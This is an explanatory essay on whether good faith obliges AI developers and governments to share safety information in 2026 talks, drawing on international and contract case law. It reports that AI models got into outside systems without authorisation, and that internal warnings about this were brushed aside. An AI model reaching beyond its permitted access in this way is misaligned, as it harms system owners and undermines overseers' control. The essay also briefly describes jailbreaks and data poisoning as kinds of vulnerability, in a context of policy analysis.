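# Good faith and withheld information in AI safety negotiations

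## Which AI safety talks are under way, and what have the parties agreed to?

Companies that build advanced AI and the governments of the countries they work in now hold talks about dangers they all face, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems on its own. Each participant knows things about its own systems that the others need in order to judge the danger and cannot easily find out for themselves. Good faith in these talks means participating honestly and being willing to reach agreement and consider the others' interests. It is far less clear how much information good faith requires a participant to share.

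Suppose a company's testers find a way around the filter that stops its newest model from helping with biological weapons. Its rivals build their filters in much the same way, so the method probably works on theirs too. A week later, the company's staff meet the rivals to agree on how long everyone should test a model before releasing it. The rivals believe that the filters work, and they propose a short period. That suits the company, which has a launch planned. Nobody asks about filters, and the company's staff don't mention them. Nobody has lied, but the rivals have judged a risk and accepted a rule without knowing a fact that would probably have changed their minds about both.

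The company and its rivals are *parties*, which here means any companies, governments or other bodies that take part in safety talks. They are also *frontier developers*, companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The test result is *material safety information* because it could change another party's judgement of a shared risk or of the terms under discussion. The company is *withholding* the result if it knowingly keeps it to itself, whether or not it has a good reason. One such reason may be an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as the harm a working trick does if it leaks. But this would be a weak excuse for the company in the example, which could have told its rivals that the filters fail without telling them how.

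Whether the company has also broken a promise depends on which set of talks the meeting is part of. Four sets stand out at the end of 2026, and they differ considerably in who takes part and what the parties have put in writing.

| Setting | Parties | Subject, and what they are to share | Binding force | Term on good faith or a duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | The Forum's member firms | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Voluntary, though all members signed | None in the Forum's public descriptions |
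| Company talks, reported September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | A standards body for the industry; nothing public on sharing | No published agreement | No text to read |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | President Trump and the heads of six companies | Controls and audits inside each company; regular meetings on standards | "Morally binding", in Trump's words | None; audit reports go to each company's own board |
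| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The two governments | Views on risks and benefits; warnings of serious incidents | A political undertaking between two leaders | None in either government's published summary |

### The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its mandate was to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. In March 2025, all its member firms signed an agreement on sharing such information among themselves.

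According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). The second is threats, which are attempts to steal or tamper with a model, together with clues about who is behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking, acting without human direction, or helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

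The filter trick is a vulnerability, and it unlocks a capability of concern. So if the company in the example belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, it has a confidential channel made for exactly this case, with legal protections that the members' lawyers spent about a year working out. Nothing the Forum has published would oblige the company to use it. The Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) describes a "voluntary agreement that enables signatories to share information", and each member decides what to share. Neither the announcement nor the update mentions good faith, a deadline for reporting, or any consequence for a member that stays silent.

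Before the signing, the Forum tried out the idea with briefings on work that members had already published, including Anthropic's findings on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models, and helped notify researchers at the other firms. This was an easy test because the material was already public. According to the update, members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has used these exchanges to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions that either a student or an attacker might ask. But this account comes from the Forum, which runs the scheme, and it gives no counts or names, so an outsider cannot tell how much members have shared or whether one of them withheld something for months. Confidentiality makes some of this vagueness unavoidable.

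The scope is deliberately narrow. The three categories leave out release dates, training plans and how fast a company's AI is improving, which are the facts that matter most in any talks about slowing down. They also do not mention incidents. If a company's AI agent broke into somebody else's computers, the ability it used might count as a capability of concern, but the break-in itself has no obvious place in the list.

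Governments and frontier developers outside the Frontier Model Forum do not receive the information. In 2026 the Forum planned to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build further channels with governments as needed. It also wants to share tools that are too hazardous to publish. It says the whole arrangement complies with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another.

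### The talks among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had discussed creating a standards body for the whole industry. The discussions had begun before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that month calling on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

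According to the summary of the essay in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei hopes that the leading companies will agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, with badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called that a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

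There is much less information about the talks themselves. Business Today reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver so that the companies could coordinate on safety without antitrust trouble. Lehane said OpenAI's view was that they could work together without one. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's employees that a standards body would have to be formed without the US government leading the effort.

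The public knows who is talking and roughly what about, but the companies have released no agenda or agreement. They may have set rules for the talks, perhaps on confidentiality or on what each company must disclose, but they have published none. This is awkward because these talks come closest to the meeting in the example. A standards body has to decide which tests a model should pass, and the best guide is knowledge of where existing models and safeguards have failed. The companies hold most of that knowledge. A member that withheld its failures could help write a test it already knew was too easy.

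### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed a safety document with the AI industry's leaders, although he dismissed the safety concerns behind these talks as a "hoax". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to adopt it.

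The accord fills one page, with a second for the signatures, and two news reports reproduce its operative clauses: The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems;
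2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

Suppose the company with the broken filter has signed the accord. Its monitoring should detect the problem, its internal team should arrange a repair, the auditor may well hear of it, and a report should reach the board committee. But no clause requires the company to inform the other five signatories, whose filters may have the same flaw, or the government, whose president also signed. The companies did agree to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", but the accord has no rule on what they must share at those meetings.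 The clauses that the two reports quote contain neither the words "good faith" nor any duty to disclose.

The four layers still have substance, because they address a different failure. Mascellino connects the clause on hacking with admissions made before the signing. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own. On the day of the ceremony, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that hears directly from the safety team might catch that kind of failure. In the filter example, one company withholds information from another, and the accord provides only the meetings to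 address that.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the signatories did not create a common auditor or choose a single testing method. Two companies could therefore bring honest audit reports to a meeting and be unable to compare them.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The accord adds no regulatory requirement. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Whether anyone could hold a company to its public promise before then is a separate legal question. The commitment does not depend on the individuals who signed, since the wording is "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That already matters for Nvidia, because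 Huang resigned from the company in November.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The talks between the US and Chinese governments have moved fastest and have the least detailed text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that, amid fierce competition and accusations of AI theft, the two sides had agreed to keep talking and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

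The leaders took up the proposal at their summit that week. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose terms appear in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange to take place by November. They also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China listed the same two items in an eight-point consensus, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, though its foreign ministry kept the term "artificial intelligence" and said only that it respected the American wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, but analysts in the article valued the new working groups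 as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

A commitment to exchange views is modest, because a government can fully meet it while withholding all its test results. Neither summary contains a good-faith clause or a list of facts that the parties must disclose.

The channel sounds more demanding, but what it requires depends on the word "incident", which the governments have not publicly defined. Straight after the summit, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, reported in Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving AI, and that the talks should protect both from the risks and prevent misunderstandings.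 A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. The answer matters because a party can withhold an incident only if the event counts as one. The broken filter probably would not, because nobody has misused it yet and an unfavourable test result is not an incident in the ordinary sense. It would fit better in the dialogue, where Bessent expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". But a government can share its testing methods without revealing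 what the tests found.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) describes it as a plan for the relationship in general. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and attributed a pledge of greater cooperation on AI to the Chinese account of the meeting.

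The most definite result became public a day later, when Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The public record is therefore one official's description of an oral understanding, with no wording that either side could later cite to the other. In the same interview Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them.

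A firmer agreement looks unlikely for now. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Lower-level talks were still due to continue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, describes the September meeting between He and Bessent as the first round of the dialogue and says the next was confirmed for 27 November. No public account of that next round seems to have appeared by early December. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

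## What does good faith require of parties who negotiate?

None of the four sets of talks has a published good-faith clause, so any duty to negotiate in good faith would have to come from general law or from a promise the parties have kept private. No court appears to have ruled on AI safety talks, but judges have ruled on how states should negotiate over a lake, a stretch of seabed and the name of a country, and on how companies should negotiate over licences and takeovers.

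International courts' rulings make most sense as answers to three separate questions: whether a party must negotiate at all, how it must behave once it does, and whether it must agree to anything in the end. A failure to agree, for instance, doesn't prove that somebody behaved badly, though the two are easily confused. These courts deal with states, while companies that negotiate with one another are subject to contract law, which varies a good deal from place to place.

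### Must a party negotiate at all?

A state does not have to negotiate unless it has bound itself to do so. The clearest authority is *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. Bolivia lost its coast after a nineteenth-century war with Chile, and the two countries talked on and off for about a century about restoring its access to the sea. In 1977 their foreign ministers publicly committed to do their part to bring the negotiations to a "happy end". As late as 2010 the two governments were discussing a Bolivian enclave on the Chilean coast. The talks ended in 2011, and Bolivia later asked the court to declare that Chile was obliged to negotiate.

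The court refused by twelve votes to three. States are free to start negotiations and to end them. They can agree to bind themselves to negotiate, but talking alone doesn't show that they have. The words they used, the subject and the conditions of the talks must show that they meant to take on a legal obligation.

Bolivia also argued that Chile had consented by staying silent when Bolivia spoke publicly of negotiations. The court answered that silence can count as consent only where the other state's conduct calls for a response. Bolivia also relied on estoppel, a rule that can hold a party to what it has led another to rely on, but it couldn't show that it had changed its position to its own disadvantage. Finally, it argued that a century of declarations together created a duty even if no single one did. The court replied that combining grounds that each fail separately does not create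 a duty.

The dissenters found this too strict. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson* reads a Chilean memorandum with Bolivia's reply, and the joint declarations of 1975 and 1977, as treaties that obliged Chile to negotiate. Judge Daudet objected to the judgment's "excessive formalism" in a dissent published with it (International Court of Justice, 2018).

A claim based on the US–China dialogue would be weaker than Bolivia's, since the two governments' summaries read like a political plan. Under the 2018 test, either government could probably leave the dialogue without breaking international law. A fuller text that they have not released could change that, because the court considers all the evidence of what the parties intended.

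The oral understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI could be binding, since the International Court of Justice confirmed in the same judgment that unwritten agreements can bind states. But such agreements are binding only if the states meant to bind themselves, and one minister's description on television is weak evidence of what two presidents intended.

Bolivia also looked for a duty to negotiate in the United Nations Charter, which obliges states to settle their disputes peacefully. The International Court of Justice pointed out that the Charter lets states choose the method, and that negotiation is only one of those it lists, along with others such as mediation and arbitration. The court had described the duty more broadly in the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, decided in 1969, where it traced the duty to "a principle which underlies all international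 relations". But the states in that case had already agreed to negotiate, and the law of the seabed required them to fix their boundaries by agreement, so the court had little need to rely on the broader principle.

The court came closer to a general duty in July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. The judges found that states must prevent significant damage to the environment and "cooperate in good faith", according to *Climate*, an account from UNRIC, a United Nations information office. *A landmark climate verdict*, an analysis by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, places both duties in customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Customary duties bind even states outside the Paris Agreement. Caroline Foster, in *The "Duty To Cooperate"*, sees growing momentum towards wider recognition of such duties.

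The argument for putting AI in the same category is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy between carbon dioxide and an engineered disease or runaway cyberattack, which would cross borders as easily. In the United Nations text of the opinion, the heading for this duty limits it to "the protection of the environment". To establish a similar custom for AI, a state would have to meet the test from the 1969 seabed case, which requires extensive and nearly uniform practice that states follow because they think the law requires it. The US–China dialogue is less than three months old, and neither government's summary describes it as legally required. Even if a duty to cooperate on AI existed, it would not settle whether a state had to negotiate any particular agreement.

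Companies are even freer to refuse or leave negotiations. No general rule of contract law requires a firm to negotiate with its rivals, and no published term stops a company from leaving the Frontier Model Forum's scheme or the talks on a standards body. The White House accord does call for regular meetings, but a company sued for missing one would surely cite Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding" to argue that it had no legal duty to attend.

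In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act requires employers to bargain in good faith with a union their workers have chosen. No legislature appears to have imposed an equivalent duty on AI developers.

### How must a party behave once it negotiates?

In the 1969 case, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to set their North Sea floor boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, a method that draws each boundary equally far from the two countries' coasts. Germany's coast curves inwards, so the method would have left it with a small share. Germany could not accept this result, but during talks in 1965 and 1966 the Danes and the Dutch were convinced that the law required equidistance and saw no reason to depart from it.

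The International Court of Justice found that these talks had fallen short of the duty to negotiate, which requires more than going through a formal process. Negotiations must be "meaningful", and they are not when either party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". A party can fail this test without lying. The Danes and the Dutch sincerely believed they were right, and the court still expected them to negotiate again.

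An earlier case supplied a list of misconduct that the court still draws on. France planned to dam Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees, send its water down another valley to generate electricity, and return it through a tunnel before the river reached Spain. Spain said that France needed its consent. The judges in the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) described duties to negotiate as real obligations, and gave examples of conduct that could bring sanctions:

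- breaking off the discussions without justification;
- abnormal delay;
- disregarding the agreed procedures;
- systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

France did well by this measure. It first offered compensation without returning any water, then offered to return some of the water, and then all of it. In 1956 it proposed timing the flow to suit Spanish farmers and keeping a reserve for dry years. The Spanish delegation answered that any diversion was unacceptable and that discussing amounts was useless. The tribunal found that France had met its obligations.

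The company with the broken filter might also meet this standard. It could attend every meeting, answer its rivals' drafts and compromise on the length of the testing period, all without mentioning its test result. The list covers compromise and procedure but doesn't mention withheld facts. France did have to notify Spain of its plans, but only because an agreement of 1866 required it. The tribunal read that agreement strictly, and held that France could not excuse itself by deciding that the works were harmless, because the state that might suffer from them was the sole judge of its own interests. AI developers could write a similar clause that requires them to notify each other of safety flaws.

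The company might still owe its rivals "reasonable regard" for their interests, a phrase from the fullest modern statement of the duty to negotiate in good faith, in the International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011). A company seems to show little regard for its rivals if it lets them rely on a safeguard that it knows to be broken. Whether this creates a duty to speak depends on the separate law of disclosure.

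The 2011 case also shows how difficult bad faith is to prove. In 1995 Greece and what was then called the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia agreed to keep negotiating about the latter's name. Their agreement did not mention good faith, but the court read the duty into it, so states that bind themselves to negotiate must do so in good faith. Greece accused its neighbour of being inflexible and of undermining the talks by using the disputed name elsewhere.

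The judges said that unbending public statements by leaders on both sides raised concerns, but they also found signs of movement. In March 2008 a United Nations mediator suggested the name "Republic of Macedonia (Skopje)". The neighbour was willing to put it to a referendum, but Greece rejected it. Sixteen years without agreement did not prove a breach. An accuser needs "clear and convincing evidence", which may be circumstantial but cannot rest on disputable inferences. The Arbitral Tribunal had also started from the principle that nobody should presume bad faith.

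Suppose the United States and China did owe each other this duty. Trump's statement that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and Bessent's description of Chinese models as dangerous would both sound inflexible. Under the 2011 judgment, though, they would be weak evidence of a breach, especially as the dialogue concerns risks and testing methods, not a treaty to regulate AI. A missed meeting would be stronger evidence, since the Lake Lanoux list includes unjustified delay, but the lack of a public account of the November round does not prove that either side stayed away.

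Labour lawyers call a subtler kind of bad faith *surface bargaining*, in which a party appears to negotiate but has no intention of reaching an agreement. It may make proposals that the other side could never accept, refuse to offer alternatives, go back on settled points or raise new issues late in the negotiations. None of these is conclusive, so American and Canadian tribunals look at the party's conduct as a whole. They also have to distinguish surface bargaining from lawful hard bargaining, in which an employer takes a firm position, explains it and refuses to move. In the United States, proving surface bargaining usually takes further evidence, such as something a manager said outside the negotiations.

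An AI company could do something similar. It might join talks on a standards body to persuade legislators that they need not act, and then keep the talks from finishing. To outsiders, this would look much like an honest disagreement about a hard technical subject. Labour law does not govern such talks, but its method of examining the whole course of the negotiations and what the company's people said elsewhere would work well here. A union can also complain to a labour board with power to investigate, but a rival developer has no such board and would have to rely on leaks or a lawsuit.

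### Can companies bind themselves to negotiate in good faith?

English courts have been sceptical of a duty to negotiate in good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic processing business promised prospective buyers that they would stop dealing with anyone else, then sold the business to a third party. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held that the buyers could not enforce the promise because it had no time limit and because an agreement to negotiate in good faith was too uncertain for a court to apply. A promise not to deal with others for a fixed period can be binding, because a judge can easily tell whether the seller has kept it.

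The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules for international commercial contracts written by an intergovernmental institute in Rome, take nearly the opposite view. Under Article 2.1.15, a party is free to negotiate and is not liable if the talks fail. But a party that negotiates or breaks off talks in bad faith is liable for the other side's losses. One example in the article is a party that starts or continues talks while intending not to agree, which is surface bargaining between businesses. The injured side does not have to show that anyone promised to negotiate in good faith. However, the Principles are not binding in themselves, and they usually apply because the parties have chosen them or an arbitrator has turned to them.

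Delaware enforces a duty to negotiate in good faith when the parties have expressly promised to do so. The leading case, *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), concerned a smallpox drug. SIGA, which was short of money, outlined a licence with PharmAthene in a term sheet marked non-binding. The two companies then planned a merger and promised that, if it fell through, they would negotiate a licence in good faith in line with the term sheet. After the drug's prospects improved, SIGA ended the merger talks and demanded far better terms, including an upfront payment of $100 million instead of $6 million. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the promise to negotiate was binding even though the term sheet was not, and upheld the finding that SIGA had acted in bad faith.

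This matters for AI companies because their bargaining positions can change just as abruptly. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed an outline for a standards body, promised to negotiate the details in good faith and chose Delaware law. If one of them then trained a much stronger model and proposed new terms that exempted it from most of the tests, the dispute would closely resemble SIGA. Without the promise, the others would have little basis for a complaint. American courts read a duty of good faith into contracts generally, but it covers how the parties carry out a contract and does not usually extend to the bargaining beforehand. A company's registration in Delaware would not help either, because it does not decide which law governs the company's agreements with others.

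None of the three companies has published a promise of this kind, and outsiders cannot tell which law applies to the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. As far as public information shows, a company in voluntary talks is bound by the ordinary law against deception and by any agreements it has signed. The judgments about states, the labour cases and the UNIDROIT Principles are at most persuasive authority.

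### Must the parties reach agreement?

Good faith hardly ever requires the parties to reach agreement. In its answer to Spain, the Arbitral Tribunal explained that if France could not build without Spain's agreement, Spain could in effect veto, for any reason or none, what France did on its own land. The preferred rule in international practice is therefore that states must seek agreement but may act without reaching it. France could go ahead once it had negotiated properly and given Spanish interests a reasonable place in its plans.

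In AI safety talks, a company may refuse a proposed testing period, and a government may reject a limit on training, without the refusal alone showing bad faith. Even an express duty to negotiate does not require the parties to reach agreement. *SIGA* brings that duty closer to a duty to agree, because the court allowed damages based on the licence the two companies would have agreed on if SIGA had negotiated in good faith, though it did not make them sign one.

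Nuclear disarmament is the main exception. Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. In an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) unanimously found that this includes "an obligation to achieve a precise result". The parties must therefore conclude the negotiations as well as pursue them, although the article does not contain the word "conclude".

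This may have achieved little. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the nuclear powers have kept their weapons. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the United Nations adopted in 2017 and which took effect in 2021, to the opinion and Article VI. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

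The United States and China are both parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they already owe each other a written duty of good faith on nuclear weapons. They could write a similar duty for AI. In its 2018 judgment, the International Court of Justice treated Article VI of the treaty as an example of what states may choose to promise. The strength of such a duty depends on its wording. An undertaking "to exchange views" requires much less than an undertaking to conclude a treaty.

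If the two governments did sign a treaty, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would become relevant. Article 26 requires states to perform every treaty in force in good faith. Before a treaty is in force, Article 18 forbids a state that has signed it subject to ratification from doing anything that would defeat its object and purpose, unless the state has made clear that it does not intend to join. If a treaty required each government to declare its stock of advanced AI chips, a government that signed it and then moved half its chips to secret warehouses before ratification would struggle to defend itself under Article 18. The United States has never ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. Neither article applies to the present talks, because the two governments are still only negotiating.

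### Does good faith conflict with a negotiator's self-interest?

The best-known objection to a duty to negotiate in good faith comes from *Walford v Miles*, where Lord Ackner, in the leading speech, called it "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". In his view, each side is entitled to pursue its own interest, so it may threaten to leave in the hope of a better offer and may leave if none comes. He also thought the duty unworkable because a court could not tell when a party had a proper reason to withdraw. AI companies have investors who expect them to compete, and governments have citizens to protect, so the objection applies to them at least as strongly as to the sellers of the photography business in that case.

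A party that has to consider other people's interests in a negotiation need not rank them above its own. In the Lake Lanoux award, the Arbitral Tribunal held that France had to try to satisfy Spain's interests only so far as was "compatible with the pursuit of its own interests". Spain would have accepted either of two other schemes and thought that they would cost France little, but France was free to choose the scheme that suited it best. The tribunal wrote that "France is entitled to exercise her rights; she cannot ignore Spanish interests." Similarly, in *Gold Group v BDW* (2010), the English High Court held that a contract's good-faith clause did not require a party to give up its own interests.

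Lord Ackner's complaint that the duty is unworkable is harder to dismiss. Courts and labour boards do apply it, but they demand a lot of evidence and leave most selfish bargaining alone. In practice they find a breach only when a party stalls or pretends to negotiate and there is evidence of it, so a company that bargains selfishly but plausibly will usually get away with it.

Even Lord Ackner said that a negotiator must not make misrepresentations, and the disappointed buyers in *Walford* kept £700 in damages on that ground. He still let negotiators withhold a lot, since knowing something the other side doesn't is often how a negotiator gets a good price. But he was describing a sale, in which each extra pound for the seller comes from the buyer, and safety talks are only partly like that. If a company keeps quiet about a flaw in a rival's filter and somebody uses the flaw to make a biological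 weapon, that company is in danger along with everyone else.

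## When does keeping silent breach good faith?

A negotiator may normally keep what it knows to itself. The classic American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a dispute over a sale of tobacco. In February 1815 Hector Organ was bargaining for the tobacco in New Orleans with Francis Girault, a partner in the selling firm. Before they reached a deal, Organ learned that Britain and the United States had made peace. Girault, who had not heard, asked him whether there was any news that might raise the price. According to the sellers' lawyer, Organ stayed silent, and the two men closed the deal. The news raised the tobacco's value by 30 to 50 per cent, and the sellers took the tobacco back.

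Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ did not have to share the news. He thought a duty to share would be hard to keep within limits where the "means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But he added that neither side may say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other". The trial judge had told the jury to find for Organ, so Marshall sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had deceived Girault.

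These arguments were already old when the case was decided. A footnote to the case translates the French jurist Pothier on a puzzle from Cicero, in which a merchant brings grain to Rhodes during a shortage and knows that more ships are close behind. The puzzle is whether he may sell at the high price without mentioning them. Most writers on natural law thought he could, because the profit rewarded him for getting there first. Pothier found this hard to reconcile with conscience when the price was certain to collapse within days, though he agreed that no court would help the buyers. He was stricter about defects in the goods themselves, which he thought good faith required a seller to disclose.

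A broken safety filter is more like a defect than news of a fleet, but the company in the running example isn't selling its filter to its rivals. By default it may keep quiet about the flaw, just as it may about its launch date or the longest testing period it would accept. The rivals would need an exception to show that its silence was wrong.

### When does silence mislead?

Silence can deceive when a party's own words or conduct have given the other side a false belief. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *C.M. Callow Inc. v. Zollinger* (2020), a contractor cleared snow for a group of condominium corporations under a two-winter contract that the corporations could end on ten days' notice. Early in 2013 they decided to end it and didn't tell him. Over the spring and summer they discussed a renewal with him as though it was likely, and he did extra work for free to encourage them to renew. The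 trial judge found that they knew why he was doing it and still let him think his contract was safe. They gave notice in September, when it was too late for him to find other work for the winter.

Five of the nine judges held that the corporations had broken the duty of honest performance that is part of every contract. The corporations did not have to tell the contractor what they had decided, but they could not mislead him about it. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, a party can mislead through half-truths, omissions and sometimes silence, and must correct a false impression its actions have created. Three more judges agreed that he deserved compensation but for different reasons. The dissenting judge found that the corporations had neither lied to him nor knowingly misled him.

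Suppose the company with the broken filter tells its rivals that the filter stopped every attack in March. The statement is accurate, but it is a half-truth because the company's testers got past the filter in April. Or suppose the company praised the filter in March, believing what it said, and then discovered the flaw. If it stayed silent, it would leave its rivals with a false impression that it had created.

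The Canadian duty covers only dishonesty directly linked to the performance of an existing contract, and most AI safety talks take place before there is one. The law of misrepresentation does cover negotiations, and it too can treat a half-truth as a false statement. In the original example, though, nobody asked about filters and the company said nothing. If the rivals trust their filters because of their own tests, the company did not create their mistake, and neither rule clearly applies to its silence.

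### Which claims must a party be able to prove?

A party that uses a fact as an argument may have to show its evidence. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co* (1956), a union wanted a pay rise, and the company said it could afford a rise of no more than two and a half cents an hour but refused to open its books. The US Supreme Court upheld the labour board's finding that the company had not bargained in good faith. The Court reasoned that an argument worth making in bargaining is "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy", a passage the Ninth Circuit later quoted in *National Labor Relations Board, Petitioner, v. Western Wirebound Box Co., Respondent* (1966).

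Refusing to provide proof is not automatically bad faith. According to the *Michigan Law Review*'s note on the case, *Duty of Employer to Substantiate Claim of Inability to Pay*, the holding was that a refusal "may support" a finding of bad faith. The duty also depends on what the employer has claimed. In a later case, covered in the same journal's *Duty of Employer to Furnish Information Relating to Ability to Pay*, the board let employers withhold their production and sales totals because they had never said they couldn't pay. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit held in 2006 that a plastics company had to produce documents once it had clearly claimed inability to pay, although the board had accepted the company's refusal.

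Claims about competition are harder to classify. After a court sent one such case back to the labour board (NLRB), the board found that the employer had committed no violation by refusing to support its claim of competitive disadvantage. *Substantiating “Competitive Disadvantage” Claims*, also in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that employers should have to support these claims too.

If the same rule applied to AI safety talks, a company that argued for a two-month testing period by claiming that its filter works would have to show its test results when a rival asked. So would a government that opposed a requirement by claiming that its laboratories already met it. A company that said only that longer testing would let others overtake it might be able to keep its results private. But a party could avoid disclosure by making no claims, so the first company would be safest saying nothing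 about its filter and leaving the argument to its rivals.

### When must a party warn others of a danger?

International law comes closer to a duty to volunteer information. In the *Pulp Mills* case (2010), the International Court of Justice considered two mills that Uruguay had approved on a river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint commission of any works that might affect the river. If the commission found that the works might cause significant damage, or could not decide within 30 days, the country had to notify its neighbour and supply the technical data. The neighbour then had 180 days to respond.

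The commission repeatedly asked Uruguay about the first mill. In May 2003 Uruguay sent a public summary of the environmental assessment. The commission called this inadequate and asked twice more, but Uruguay authorised the mill in October and sent Argentina the assessment only afterwards. Uruguay gave the commission no documents about the second mill.

Uruguay argued that the mill companies had told the commission about the plans. The judges answered that information from other sources cannot replace what the state itself must provide. A state has to inform the commission before it authorises the works, so that its neighbour can judge the plan on "the fullest possible information" and negotiate changes. The judges also treated the duty to inform as separate from the duty to prevent damage, so a state can break the first even if the river comes to no harm.

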